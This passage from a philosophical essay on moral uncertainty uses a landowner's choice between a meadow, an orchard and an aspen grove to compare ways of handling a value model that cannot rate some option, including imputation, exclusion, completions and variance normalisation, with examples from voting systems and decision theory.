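Chernov and Vovk's main theorem looks more promising for value theories because each expert can judge all forecasts by its own loss function, and the learner can still do nearly as well as each expert by that expert's standard. But every loss function must be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimises its expected loss by reporting the true probability. The experts may disagree about how much an error matters, but they all accept the true probability as the best forecast. M1 and M2 have no such point of agreement, since they rank the meadow and the orchard differently even when all the facts are known.

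The method remains useful for the factual part of a decision, such as how large the grove will grow or whether its roots will spread. The landowner can also check one assumption behind renormalised valuations, that M2 and M3 are a good guide to M1. M1 has values for the meadow and the orchard, so she can hide them and see how well the other two models predict them. The average of M2 and M3 is 0.44 for the meadow, where M1's value is 0.7, and 0.64 for the orchard, where M1's value is 0.4. Those errors are 0.26 and 0.24. Writing 0.5 in the empty cell would have been closer both times, although two options are very little evidence.

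## Filling in a worst-case or other fixed value

The landowner does not have to estimate M1's missing valuation from M2 and M3. She can pick a number by some fixed rule, write it in M1's empty cell and finish her original sum. This is imputation, and its most cautious form, worst-case imputation, puts in the lowest value. With *x* in the cell, the grove's total is

N: 0.5 × *x* + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.39 + 0.5*x*

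Every option has a single total again, so there are no cycles. The grove's total exceeds the meadow's 0.57 exactly when the rule sets *x* above 0.36.

### Which value is the worst?

"The lowest value" has two natural readings, and they lead to different choices. The lowest point on the landowner's scale is 0. With 0 in the cell, the grove scores 0.39 and she keeps the meadow. But the lowest value M1 gives any option she actually has is 0.4, for the orchard. With 0.4 in the cell, the grove scores 0.59 and she plants aspens. Both rules are pessimistic, but the first treats the grove as the barest land on the scale, while the second treats it only as no better than the worst of her familiar options.

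She could also use a less pessimistic number, such as 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, or 0.55, the average of M1's two values. A third option is the value of the status quo, which is 0.7 because the field is a meadow now.

| Number written in M1's cell | *x* | Aspen grove | Thin grove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of the scale | 0 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| M1's lowest value on the menu | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
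| Midpoint of the scale | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| M1's own average | 0.55 | 0.665 | 0.545 |
| M1's value for the status quo | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The original grove does so well on M2 and M3 that it beats the meadow in every row except the first. The thin grove beats the meadow only in the last row.

The status-quo value has an appealing rationale. M1 gives the landowner no reason for or against changing the field to a grove, so she treats the change as neutral. The grove then leads the meadow by 0.17, as it does under pairwise abstention. But this rule gives improbable models too much power. Suppose no aspens are available and the neighbour again proposes his energy scheme, which only M4 can value, at 0.95. For M1, M2 and M3, she enters each model's value for the meadow. The proposal then beats the meadow as long as M4 values the meadow below 0.95, and the orchard is too far behind to matter.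 If she entered 0.5 in the empty cells instead, the proposal would score about 0.50 and lose.

### Leaving a term out means writing zero

Dropping M1's term from the grove's sum, without dividing by the coverage afterwards, has the same effect as filling in 0 for M1. The grove scores 0.39 either way. This method therefore makes an assumption about M1, even though it seems to avoid one. The assumption is the most pessimistic that the scale allows only because M1's scale starts at 0.

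Suppose M1 instead records how far a field falls short of the highest possible score. This subtracts 1 from each of its values, so the meadow gets −0.3 and the orchard −0.6. M1's preferences are the same as before, but the totals become

A: −0.15 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.07

B: −0.30 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.02

N: 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39

and the grove wins by a wide margin. Zero is now the top of M1's scale, so the omitted term counts as the best possible value. Some moral theories really do have scales like this. A theory that counts only harms gives every option a value of zero or less, and leaving out its term treats an option that it cannot value as harmless.

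A floor taken from M1's own values moves with the scale. M1's lowest value on the menu is now −0.6, which gives the grove 0.39 − 0.30 = 0.09. The grove still leads the meadow by 0.02, as it did when the totals were 0.59 and 0.57. M1's average and its value for the status quo also move with the scale. The zero points of M2 and M3 do not matter under any of these rules. Subtracting 0.8 from M2's values changed the winner under renormalisation, but here it lowers all three totals by 0.24.

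However, a floor taken from the menu changes with the menu. Suppose someone suggests turning the field into a car park, which M1 values at 0.05 and the other models at 0. The landowner would never choose it, but it lowers M1's worst value from 0.4 to 0.05. The grove's score drops from 0.59 to 0.415, and she keeps the meadow. Anyone who prefers the meadow can therefore get it by proposing a car park. Filling in M1's average instead is less sensitive to the added option, because the average falls only to about 0.38 and the grove still wins narrowly with 0.58. She could prevent this manipulation by taking the floor from a fixed list of fields that she draws up before she sees the options.

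### Striking the option off the menu

A simpler policy is to refuse to consider any option that some model cannot value. This has the same effect as an extremely low floor. A low enough *x* puts the grove's total below those of the other options, and lowering *x* further changes nothing. On the landowner's scale, 0 is already low enough, because an option that M1 cannot value then scores at most 0.5, even if M2 and M3 both give it the maximum, so it cannot beat the meadow.

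The two policies come apart when the silent model is improbable. Suppose the landowner's credence in M1 is only 0.0001, and M2 and M3 have almost 0.6 and 0.4. Apart from M1's tiny term, the grove scores about 0.78 and the orchard, now the best alternative, about 0.64. With 0 in the empty cell, the grove wins easily. To reverse this, she would have to enter a value below about −1,400 on a scale that otherwise runs from 0 to 1. Exclusion reverses it at any credence above zero, so a model that she considers almost certainly false has a veto over every option it cannot describe. (Bargaining rules can create a similar veto.)

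### When caution pays

A low fill-in value makes most sense if someone is searching for loopholes. In the earlier search over 200 options, renormalisation chose an option with a missing value over a better one. Filling in 0 would have prevented that mistake, but so would filling in 0.5, the true average of the missing values. An ordinary search therefore needs only a realistic value.

Deliberately searching for options that a model cannot value is more dangerous. Suppose an adviser wants the landowner to plant an orchard instead of keeping the meadow. He replaces the trees in his plan with a variety that spreads through its roots, as aspens do. M2 and M3 value the new orchard exactly as they valued the old one, but M1 can no longer count the trees, so it no longer gives the orchard a low value of 0.4. If the landowner fills in the midpoint, the orchard's overall value rises from 0.52 to 0.57,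 the same as the meadow's. If the landowner instead fills in M1's lowest value on the menu, that value is 0.7, because the meadow is now the only option that M1 can value, and the orchard wins with 0.67.

Of the values in the table, only the lowest point on the scale ensures that no one can help an option by making it impossible for some model to value, because no model could have valued it any lower.

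Caution also seems sensible if a choice is hard to undo. Suppose the landowner expects to work out within a year how M1 should count aspens. She thinks the grove is equally likely to score 0.05 on M1, as a single plant, or 0.95, as a mass of trunks. If she plants now, the expected total is 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the meadow. If she waits, she will plant the grove if it scores 0.95, for a total of 0.865, and keep the meadow if it scores 0.05. The average is about 0.72, less whatever she loses by waiting a year. Economists call this kind of gain from waiting option value.

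Worst-case imputation would also make her wait, but for the wrong reason. The grove's expected value is still 0.64, but planting now would lose her the chance to decide later with better information. If aspens were easy to clear, she could plant at once and remove them if M1 turned out badly. A low fill-in value penalises planting equally whether or not the aspens are easy to clear. It would be more accurate to add "keep the meadow for a year, then decide" as an option and give M1's empty cell a realistic number.

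### What caution costs

Filling every empty cell with 0 makes an option's total equal to its renormalised score multiplied by its coverage. For the grove, this is 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.39. The rule therefore marks options down for being unfamiliar, whatever their quality. Over a long series of decisions, these errors do not cancel out, because they all favour the options that the models were designed to describe. In elections, according to *Why the "quorum rule"*, adding up scores with blanks as zeros is similarly biased against candidates who are "lesser-known (rather than lesser quality)".

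The harm can be much larger if values have no lower limit, because there is then no worst value to fill in. Suppose M4 has no valuation for aspens and the landowner fills in −100. Her credence in M4 is only 0.01, but its term lowers the grove's total by 1, which is the whole range of her original scale. This rules out the aspens, although nothing in M4, a theory about earth energy, counts against them. The result resembles the fanaticism that worries critics of expected choiceworthiness, except that the enormous stakes come entirely from the landowner's number rather than from the improbable theory itself.

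A cautious rule also needs a safe option to fall back on. If the aspens next door might invade both the meadow and the orchard, M1 has no complete valuation for any option, and exclusion removes them all. A moderate floor handles small risks better. If the landowner assigns 0 as M1's value in the one case in a thousand where the roots spread, the meadow's total falls only from 0.57 to about 0.5697. But if M1 has no value for any outcome of any option, every total contains the same imputed number. The choice then depends only on M2 and M3, as if M1 were ignored, however low the floor is.

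Filling in the value of the status quo fails in a similar case. Once the landowner has planted a grove, M1 has no valuation for the status quo either, so there is no number to fill in.

### Elections that count a blank as the lowest score

Several voting systems treat a missing score as the worst possible score. In STAR Voting, voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and the two candidates with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff. A blank counts as 0. The campaign for the system says this rule is meant to preserve voters' intent by helping the candidates they explicitly chose to support. It says the rule also prevents a little-known candidate with a few strong supporters from gaining an unfair advantage through a high average.

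The second reason applies well to rival models, since M4's energy proposal is that kind of candidate, but the first does not. It is reasonable to read a voter's blank as support withheld because the voter could have written a 5, whereas M1 could not have given the grove any score.

The Fedora Project, which develops a version of the Linux operating system, also elects representatives by adding up scores. Its *Elections Guide* describes the method as "score-summing, blanks treated as zero score, no quorum rule". The wording matches an entry in the "quorum rule" page's comparison of systems, which rates this method "bad behavior". In *"No opinion" option not available in voting tool*, a contributor signing as jorton complained that the software required a number for every candidate and that any voting system must offer a way to abstain. The reply was that both versions are valid forms of score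 voting and that the project had deliberately chosen this one. The ballot told voters that 0 meant "least or no preference", so an observer could not tell afterwards whether a zero meant opposition or ignorance. STAR Voting at least suggests that officials could publish the numbers of blanks and zeros separately.

*Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how much the convention matters in practice. Voters in three precincts of Orsay, near Paris, were asked to grade all 12 candidates in the 2007 French presidential election. The six grades ran from "Excellent" down to "to Reject", and the ballot stated that a missing grade meant "to Reject". The 1,733 valid ballots averaged 4.1 explicit rejections and only 0.5 blanks. Blanks were most common for obscure candidates, making up 7.2% of the entries for Frédéric Nihous, of the hunters'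 party, compared with 1.7% for Nicolas Sarkozy, who won.

Majority judgment ranks candidates by their median grade. Without the blanks, Nihous's share of "to Reject" would fall from 55.0% to about 51.5%, still a majority, and no candidate's median grade would change. This is partly because there were few blanks and partly because each blank only adds one more grade at the bottom, and how bad that grade is doesn't affect the median. An agent who took a credence-weighted median of her models' values could therefore use any floor, even −1,000,000, without letting an improbable model dominate, but her choices would no longer be sensitive to the stakes.

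The rule that a blank line counted as "to Reject" was printed on the ballot in Orsay, so voters could choose that grade by leaving the line blank or override it by ticking another. An agent's models cannot respond to the rule in this way, and in the landowner's case the missing value has half the weight. The small effect of the blanks in Orsay is therefore no reason to expect a small effect for her.

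### An attitude to the unknown

The rules so far set the filled-in value by convention. Economists have also studied a value that expresses the agent's own attitude to what she cannot foresee. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) model a person who knows that her actions may have consequences she can neither imagine nor describe. They group all such consequences under "none of the above" and ask what utility she assigns to it.

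One example concerns two medicines for the same condition. Each can succeed, fail, or have an effect that nobody has thought of. A state of the world specifies what each medicine would lead to, so there are nine states, and only four of them involve no unknown effect.

Karni and Vierø want to infer the person's attitudes from her choices, so they allow only bets that someone could settle afterwards. A promise to deliver "whatever new consequence turns up" can be kept only if one does turn up. The person therefore compares acts that may deliver the unknown consequence only in the five states that contain a new consequence. She never has to say how she would feel about getting it for certain.

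They then prove that if her preferences among these acts satisfy a set of axioms, she chooses as if maximising expected utility. Most of the axioms are versions of the usual ones for expected utility. An additional one, separability, ensures that her attitude to the unknown does not depend on an act's consequences in the states she can fully describe. The theorem yields a probability for every state, a utility for each known consequence and, on the same scale, a "utility of the unknown", which is higher the more the unknown excites her and lower the more she fears it.

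To see how the number works, let success have utility 1 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.7, and long experience has ruled out surprises. The new one succeeds with probability 0.75, fails with probability 0.15 and has an unknown effect with probability 0.1. If *u* is the utility of the unknown, the expected utilities are

Old medicine: 0.7

New medicine: 0.75 + 0.1*u*

The patient should take the new medicine if *u* is above −0.5, so she may prefer it even if she thinks an unforeseen effect would be somewhat worse than failure. If *u* is −1, she takes the old medicine, even though she would bet that the new one is more likely to succeed. Karni and Vierø point out that this combination of choices would show an observer that she has unknown effects in mind.

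A person can favour the familiar without treating the unknown as the worst case. An earlier draft by Karni and Vierø compares the known sea route from Spain to India, round the Cape of Good Hope, with an untried route to the west. The traveller will choose the Cape if the unknown is worse than a safe arrival, even if it is better than shipwreck, provided that a shipwreck on only the western route is at least as likely as one on only the Cape route.

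### Choosing the imputed value

The theorem assumes an agent who already has complete preferences, including preferences about the unknown, and the number in M1's cell summarises them. The landowner cannot use the theorem to choose that number, because high and low numbers are equally consistent with the axioms. An agent who always imputes the worst value is expressing an unusually fearful attitude, which she might be able to defend but which the axioms do not require. She can test whether she really has this attitude by asking how much more effective a new medicine would have to be before she accepted a 10% chance of an unknown effect. Someone who would switch at a success rate of 0.75, but no lower, has a utility of −0.5 for the unknown.

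The model does support using a finite number rather than exclusion, because one of its axioms rules out consequences so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. A rival model by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, as Karni and Vierø describe it, is closer to exclusion. In it, unfavourable surprises are worse than every ordinary consequence, and any act that could lead to one ranks below every act that is free of surprises. The agent also cannot say how likely a surprise is, so she cannot accept a small risk of one for a large benefit. *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2011) takes a third approach, characterising an aversion to ignorance without representing the agent's beliefs by a single set of probabilities.

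Karni and Vierø also describe what happens when an unknown consequence becomes known. If the patient learns of a specific side effect, her odds between success and failure of the new medicine stay at 5 to 1. The probability she gives to further surprises may fall, because there is one fewer left to discover, or rise, because she realises how little she knew. But their results on learning concern probabilities and do not constrain the utility of the unknown. If an agent's models kept giving low values to options they could not previously evaluate, she would have to decide for herself how far to lower the utility she assigns to the unknown.

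A more serious difficulty in applying the model to the landowner is that it deals with consequences the agent cannot describe at all, whereas she knows an aspen grove quite well. She knows roughly what it weighs and which birds nest in it, and lacks only M1's valuation. If she relied on a general attitude to the unknown, she would ignore what she knows about the grove.

Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, criticises the earlier model on related grounds, because it gives every unknown consequence the same value. People may expect good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology but bad ones from its use in warfare. Sildenafil was being tested for a different condition when an unexpected side effect led to its sale as Viagra, whereas many people feared unknown harms from the COVID-19 vaccines. In Vierø's model, an agent can distinguish several kinds of unknown, such as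 "something terrible" and "a minor inconvenience", and so have a different attitude to the surprises each action might bring.

On this view, the landowner could write a different number in each empty cell. She might give the energy proposal a low value on M1, because realigning the field could mean digging it up, and give the aspen grove a moderate one. But nobody could check these numbers. Vierø notes that an observer can verify that something unforeseen has happened, but not how the agent had expected to feel about it. A landowner who simply wants aspens could get them by writing any value above 0.36, and nobody could tell from the model that this was why she chose it.

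## Considering every value the silent model could have given

The landowner can consider every number that could fill M1's empty cell, rather than choosing one, and see which conclusions hold for all of them. A completion of a model is a way of filling all its gaps that is consistent with everything the model specifies. Every completion of M1 keeps the meadow at 0.7 and the orchard at 0.4, but the grove's value can be anything from 0 to 1.

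Under the basic rule, one option is better than another only if its total is higher for every possible value of the missing number, *x*. The meadow is better than the orchard because its total is higher and neither total depends on *x*. The grove's total is 0.39 + 0.5*x*, so it lies between 0.39 and 0.89. It is higher than the meadow's only if *x* is above 0.36, so the rule does not rank the grove and the meadow.

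This differs from a tie between the grove and the meadow, which a small subsidy for meadows would break. Here, if a subsidy raises the meadow's total to 0.58, the break-even value of *x* only moves from 0.36 to 0.38, and the completions still disagree.

### When a gap cannot change the choice

Suppose that only one option has a gap. Let *S* be its weighted value from the models that can value it, *q* the total credence of the silent models, and *L* and *H* the lowest and highest values they could have given. The option's total then lies between *S* + *qL* and *S* + *qH*. If *T* is the best total among the other options, the gap cannot change the choice when

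*S* + *qL* > *T* or *S* + *qH* < *T*

In the first case the agent takes the option whatever the missing values are, and in the second she rejects it whatever they are. The missing values therefore don't affect her decision if the break-even value (*T* − *S*)/*q* lies outside the range from *L* to *H*. On a scale from 0 to 1, they matter only if *T* − *S* is between 0 and *q*. For the grove, *T* − *S* is 0.18 and *q* is 0.5, so the missing values can change the decision.

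A low credence in the silent model now helps, though it did not in the argument about infection. If the landowner lowers her credence in M1 below about 0.26 and keeps her credences in M2 and M3 in the ratio 3:2, the grove has the highest total on every completion. At 0.25, for example, the grove's lowest possible total is 0.585, and the best alternative, the orchard, has 0.58. Small chances of an undefined outcome also become harmless. If there is one chance in a thousand that aspen roots will take over the meadow or the orchard, M1's missing value can change either total by at most 0.0005, which is far less than the meadow's lead of 0.05.

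If two options both have missing values, the landowner has to compare them one completion at a time, because their ranges can overlap even when one option is better on every completion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that aspen roots from next door will turn the field into the same grove whether she keeps the meadow or plants the orchard. The meadow's total then runs from 0.534 to 0.634 and the orchard's from 0.494 to 0.594. These ranges overlap, but the same unknown number appears in both totals, so the meadow leads by 0.04 whatever that number is.

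Carr illustrates this point with restaurants in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. Someone torn between a Taiwanese and an Indian restaurant would definitely prefer getting a dollar off at the Taiwanese one to paying full price there, but might still be torn between the discounted Taiwanese meal and the Indian one. A rule that uses only the highest and lowest value of each option cannot reproduce this pattern if the two restaurants have the same range of values.

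The condition does little to rule out the neighbour's energy scheme. Only M4, which has a credence of 0.01, can evaluate it, so the scheme's total could be anything from 0.0095 to almost 1, which leaves it unranked against nearly every other option.

### Choosing when the completions disagree

The landowner still has to decide what to do with her field. Carr surveys rules for this situation, most of them from work on agents with imprecise probabilities. Among the permissive rules, Isaac Levi's permits an option if it is best on at least one completion. Amartya Sen's is looser and forbids an option only if the same rival beats it on every completion. Both permit the meadow and the grove but forbid the orchard.

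Levi's rule and Sen's rule give different results for compromises. Suppose the landowner can plant aspens on half the field, and each model values the result halfway between the meadow and the grove, less 0.01 for a fence. The total is 0.47 + 0.25*x*. This is not the highest of the three totals for any *x*, so Levi's rule forbids the compromise. But it beats the meadow if *x* is above 0.40 and the grove if *x* is below 0.32. Sen's rule therefore permits it, because neither the meadow nor the grove beats it for every *x*.

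Permissive rules can also allow each step of a plan that is bad as a whole. The landowner is allowed to pay a fee to change her plans from a meadow to a grove, which is best if *x* is high, and then pay another to change back, which is best if *x* is low. She ends up with the meadow again, two fees poorer on every completion. Carr describes a stricter rule, Brian Weatherson's Caprice, under which a series of choices is permissible only if at least one completion supports all of them. Caprice forbids making both payments because no value of *x* supports both.

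And under either permissive rule the landowner may adopt the energy scheme. To reject it she needs a rule that uses the numbers.

| | Meadow | Aspen grove | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if *x* = 0 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Total if *x* = 1 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Average of worst and best | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.595 |
| Greatest regret | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Judging each option by its worst completion selects the meadow, as writing 0 in the empty cell did. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best totals, with more weight on the worst total expressing more pessimism. The grove beats the meadow if the weight on the worst total is below 0.64, which is equivalent to filling the cell with a number above 0.36. When only one value is missing, the Hurwicz rule is therefore equivalent to imputation.

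Another rule minimises the greatest regret. The regret of an option on a given completion is how far it falls short of the best option on that completion. If the landowner plants aspens, her greatest regret is 0.57 − 0.39 = 0.18, when *x* is 0. If she keeps the meadow, it is 0.89 − 0.57 = 0.32, when *x* is 1. Between those two, the rule selects the aspens. If the half-and-half field is available, the rule selects that instead, because its greatest regret is 0.17, even though for each value of *x* some other option is better. This is a reasonable hedge, much like giving Susan's patient drug B.

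However, an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the landowner has no half-and-half option but adds a different option whose value also depends on how M1 counts plants, with a total of 0.75 if *x* is 0 and 0.30 if *x* is 1. The grove's greatest regret rises to 0.36, while the meadow's stays at 0.32. The new option's greatest regret is 0.59, so she doesn't choose it, but adding it changes her choice from the grove to the meadow.

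Under all three of these numerical rules, the meadow ranks above the energy scheme, provided that the Hurwicz weight for pessimism is above about 0.43. Under the regret rule, the largest possible regret is about 0.56 for adopting the scheme and about 0.43 for turning it down.

### What is it worth to learn the missing number?

If the landowner might find out *x* before planting, she needs probabilities to work out how much that would be worth. Suppose she thinks every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This uniform prior is an added assumption that neither M1 nor the idea of a completion supports.

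Without learning *x*, she plants the grove, whose expected total is 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.64. If she learns *x* first, she keeps the meadow when *x* is below 0.36 and otherwise plants the grove, which then averages 0.73. Her expected total is

0.36 × 0.57 + 0.64 × 0.73 = 0.6724

so the information is worth 0.0324. The prior matters a good deal here. When she thought 0.05 and 0.95 equally likely, the grove's expected total was also 0.64, but learning the number was worth about 0.08. Regret supplies a limit that needs no prior. To someone who would otherwise plant the grove, the information cannot be worth more than 0.18, because that is the most she can lose by planting it.

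The calculation also assumes that there is a number to learn. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, imagines someone who remembers exactly what he said to a party candidate about voting for her, and knows that his words were a borderline case of a promise. Gathering evidence about whether he promised seems out of place, because he already has all the facts. The landowner may still work out how M1 should count aspens if M1 is merely unfinished, but if the gap reflects real incomparability, there is no number to find.

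### One per cent of nihilism against a billion lives

The landowner's completions are bounded because her scale has a top and a bottom. In his thesis, MacAskill considers the same rule for moral theories whose values have no such limits. He calls one option more appropriate than another if it has greater expected choiceworthiness on every completion, and counts both as appropriate if the completions disagree.

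The rule works in MacAskill's first example. Sophie has 99% credence in Kant's ethics and 1% in nihilism, and can either tell a grave lie for a slight benefit or tell the truth. He assumes that Kant's ethics ranks the two options but doesn't measure how far apart they are. If nihilism's completions are also only rankings, there are three of them: lying is better, telling the truth is better, or the two are equal. MacAskill combines rankings by giving each option points for the options below it and subtracting points for those above it, weighted by credence. Telling the truth scores higher under all three completions.

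MacAskill then gives Terry 99% credence in utilitarianism, 1% in nihilism, and a choice between saving a billion happy people and letting them die. Utilitarianism ranks saving them higher and also implies that it is enormously better. MacAskill sees no reason to restrict nihilism's completions to rankings either. On one completion, letting the people die is better by the value of a trillion lives. The expected gain from saving them is 0.99 × 1 billion, or 0.99 billion lives, and the expected loss is 0.01 × 1 trillion, or 10 billion. Different completions therefore favor different options, so the rule permits Terry to let a billion people die.

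The numerical rules do not help Terry. Nihilism's completions have no lowest or highest value, so there is no worst completion to guard against and no greatest regret to minimise. Carr similarly observes that theories that only rank options have unbounded completions. This leaves only the permissive rules, which forbid very little. Carr doubts that such theories often deserve credence. It would be absurd for a theory to rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but leave open whether the bombing was much worse than the smaller gift. Many theories that seem only to rank options may also imply rough distances between them, which would limit their completions. That reply works less well for nihilism, which implies nothing about distance.

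### Picking one completion and keeping it

Toby Ord suggested to MacAskill that an agent could choose any completion of each incomplete theory and then stick to it. This always gives an answer, and because the agent uses the same numbers every time, it avoids the cycles that pairwise abstention produced. But Terry may choose the completion on which letting a billion people die is better by a trillion lives. The proposal would then require him to let them die, whereas the previous rule only permitted it. MacAskill rejects the proposal because the agent's arbitrary first choice would determine everything that followed.

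Williams defends something close to Ord's idea for borderline cases. He holds that an act is permissible, in the sense relevant to deciding, if it is not definitely impermissible. The person who may have promised his vote must decide whether his words count as a promise, and this commits him to treating similar words the same way in future. A neutral observer cannot then fault him for breaking a promise, because that would require taking a side on whether he made one. Williams admits that such decisions should leave an agent uneasy, since the same process could just as easily have led to the opposite judgement.

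This policy is attractive for the landowner. She could resolve to count trunks, or to count genetic individuals, and apply the same standard to sassafras next year. Her choice is arbitrary, but the ordinary use of "plant" limits it to a few sensible possibilities. Terry has no such limits, because nothing in the meaning of nihilism makes one completion more reasonable than another. Ord's policy therefore depends on the agent having a good list of completions to choose from.

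### Dealing with each theory's gaps first

Both of the rejected methods combine the theories first and then deal with the incompleteness of the result. In the thesis, MacAskill instead proposes first working out, for each theory separately, what it would be rational to do if that theory were true, gaps included, and then combining the answers.

If nihilism were true, every choice would be rationally permissible. Terry is therefore 99% sure that he should save the billion people and 1% sure that either choice is permissible, so he should save them. Under this method, nihilism never affects a decision, and theories with fewer gaps no longer make the whole average undefined. MacAskill doubts that hard-line accounts can use the method, because he cannot see how they could turn each incomplete theory into a single ranking without an arbitrary choice.

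He works the method out for nihilism, and M1 is harder because it lacks a value for only one option. Under M1 alone, the landowner may choose the meadow, which is the best familiar option, or the grove, which might be better still, but not the orchard. Combining this with M2 and M3 requires numbers, and the obvious way to get them is to give both permitted options the same value, 0.7. The grove then scores highest, at 0.74.

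This treatment greatly overrates options that hardly any model can value. Suppose the choice is between the meadow, the orchard and the energy scheme. M1, M2 and M3 cannot rule the scheme out, so each would give it the same value as its best familiar option: 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The scheme's total is then about 0.67, which beats the meadow, and it would win even if M4, the only model that can value it, gave it 0. Treating all permitted options as equal does no harm for a nihilist, who uses "permissible" to mean that nothing counts for or against any choice. But an option is permissible under M1 if nobody has shown it to be worse, so treating it as equal to the best option gives it an advantage for being hard to value.

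### Putting the completions on one scale

In their later book, MacAskill and colleagues return to the original order and restrict the scale of the completions instead. Their test case is the earlier choice between saving a hundred lives and preventing a headache, with 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in the view that different people's wellbeing is incomparable. Utilitarianism assigns 1,000,000 to saving the lives, 1 to preventing the headache and 0 to doing nothing. The incomparabilist view implies only that either act is better than doing nothing, so one of its completions assigns a trillion to preventing the headache and 1 to saving the lives. Weighted by credence, preventing the headache then totals about 100 million and saving the lives about 1 million. Different completions therefore favor different acts in what should be an easy choice.

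MacAskill and colleagues object that this comparison assumes a trillion on the second view means the same as a trillion on utilitarianism. They question whether a theory with so much incomparability has values that can be compared with another theory's. A theory's influence on a plain average also depends on its unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", where the second would get far too much weight.

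For theories that share no unit, the book's general method is to rescale them so that each theory's values for the options have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean). This is meant to give equal influence to theories with equal credence. One of the book's arguments for the method is geometric and treats a theory's values for the options as the coordinates of a point. Theories that value all options equally lie along a line and have no influence on the choice, so a natural measure of a theory's influence is its distance from that line. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, which is the square root of their variance.

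The book applies this to the completion that disagrees most strongly with utilitarianism, on which saving the lives is barely better than doing nothing. Dividing utilitarianism's values by a million gives

| Option | Utilitarianism (99.99%) | Most hostile completion (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| Save a hundred lives | 1 | just above 0 |
| Prevent a headache | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Each column has a mean of about 1/3 and a variance of about 2/9, so the columns need no further rescaling. Saving the lives scores about 0.9999 and preventing the headache about 0.0001. Saving the lives stays ahead under the most hostile completion, so it stays ahead under all the others. The result would reverse only if the agent had more than 50% credence in the incomparabilist view. Equal variance thus limits an unbounded theory much as the scale from 0 to 1 limits M1.

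The method also gets Terry's case right, but for a worrying reason. If he normalises over his two options alone, every theory that ranks one above the other gives the same difference between them. Utilitarianism wins only because it has more credence, and it would win by just as much if the choice concerned one life instead of a billion. For the stakes to matter, he would have to normalise over a wider range of options.

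Tarsney raised a different objection, which the book reports in a footnote. Under classical utilitarianism, only happiness matters. Under another theory, happiness and beauty both matter but are absolutely incomparable. The two theories seem to agree about happiness, so it looks wrong to treat their values as having no common unit.

MacAskill and colleagues are not fully convinced that it is wrong, but they offer an alternative for anyone who is. The agent could apply equal variance inside the second theory, rescaling its values for happiness and for beauty until they vary equally across the options, and then match its happiness values to utilitarianism's. This gives the comparison that Tarsney wanted, but it also fixes an exchange rate between happiness and beauty, and according to the theory no such rate exists. The agent would then be using a single completion picked by a formula instead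 of considering them all. That may be acceptable as a way to reach a decision, and MacAskill and colleagues claim no more than that for it.

### Normalising a model that cannot value every option

Equal variance needs a list of options, and a silent model has no values for some of them. The landowner's example assumed a common scale. Suppose instead that she has none and must normalise. The simplest way is to calculate M1's standard deviation from only the options it has values for. For the meadow and the orchard this is 0.15, so the meadow leads the orchard by 0.3/0.15 = 2 units under M1.

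Whether this gives M1 too much influence depends on the missing value. If M1 had valued the grove at 0, its standard deviation over all three options would have been about 0.29, and the meadow would have led the orchard by only 1.05 units. If it had valued the grove at 0.55, halfway between the other two, the lead would have been 2.45 units. Leaving out the grove can therefore nearly double M1's influence or reduce it slightly. Influence is inflated most when the model would have given extreme values to the options it cannot evaluate, as with the voters whose scores were rescaled one ballot at a time.

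The book's footnote avoids this by filling the gap first and then normalising each completion over all the options, but this leaves the landowner's comparison of the orchard and the meadow undecided. M2 and M3, normalised over the three options and weighted by credence, together favour the orchard over the meadow by about 0.78. M1 favours the meadow by 0.5 × 1.05, or about 0.52, if it gives the grove 0, and by about 1.22 if it gives the grove 0.55. The orchard beats the meadow on the first completion and loses to it on the second. Every model can value both of these options, but the missing value for aspens again affects the comparison, this time by changing M1's unit of measurement.

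In their book, MacAskill and colleagues discuss a related difficulty that arises even when no values are missing. Suppose one theory values four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0 and another values them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of values have a variance of 54. If the agent notices two trivially different ways to carry out the last option and counts it twice, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses some influence. To prevent this, they give each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size and the variance stays the same.

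This would help the landowner too. If she fixed the sizes over a long list of possible uses for land, the grove would be a small part of it, and M1's unit would hardly depend on how M1 would have valued aspens. The remedy is much weaker for a model that is silent about most of the list, because its unit would depend mainly on missing values.

### When two models have gaps

If several models give no value, a completion has to supply all the missing values at once, and it is not obvious which values belong together. Carr represents an incomplete theory as a set of value functions. The set does not express uncertainty about a hidden true number, just as Chile's range of latitudes, from 17° to 56° South, does not express uncertainty about where Chile is.

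In Carr's example, an agent divides her credence equally between two theories, each represented by two functions. To take an average, she must pair a function from one theory with a function from the other. One pairing gives option A expected values of 4.5 and 0 and option B expected values of 1 and 2. Each option is best once, so Levi's rule permits both. The other pairing gives A 2.5 and 2 and B 1.5 both times, so the rule forbids B. Whether B is permitted depends on the pairing, and it is hard to see what fact about morality the pairing could represent, since the theories are rivals.

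One response, which Carr calls Maximalism, is to include every possible pairing. This avoids an arbitrary selection, but it can discard real connections between theories. Suppose we split M1's half of the credence equally between a model that values the number of plants and one that values average plant size. Neither can value the grove until someone settles what counts as a plant. If each trunk counts, the grove scores 0.95 for number and 0.3 for size. If the whole grove is one plant, it scores 0.05 for number and 1 for size. The new model gives the orchard 0.6 and the meadow 0.1, which makes the orchard the best familiar option, with a total of 0.57.

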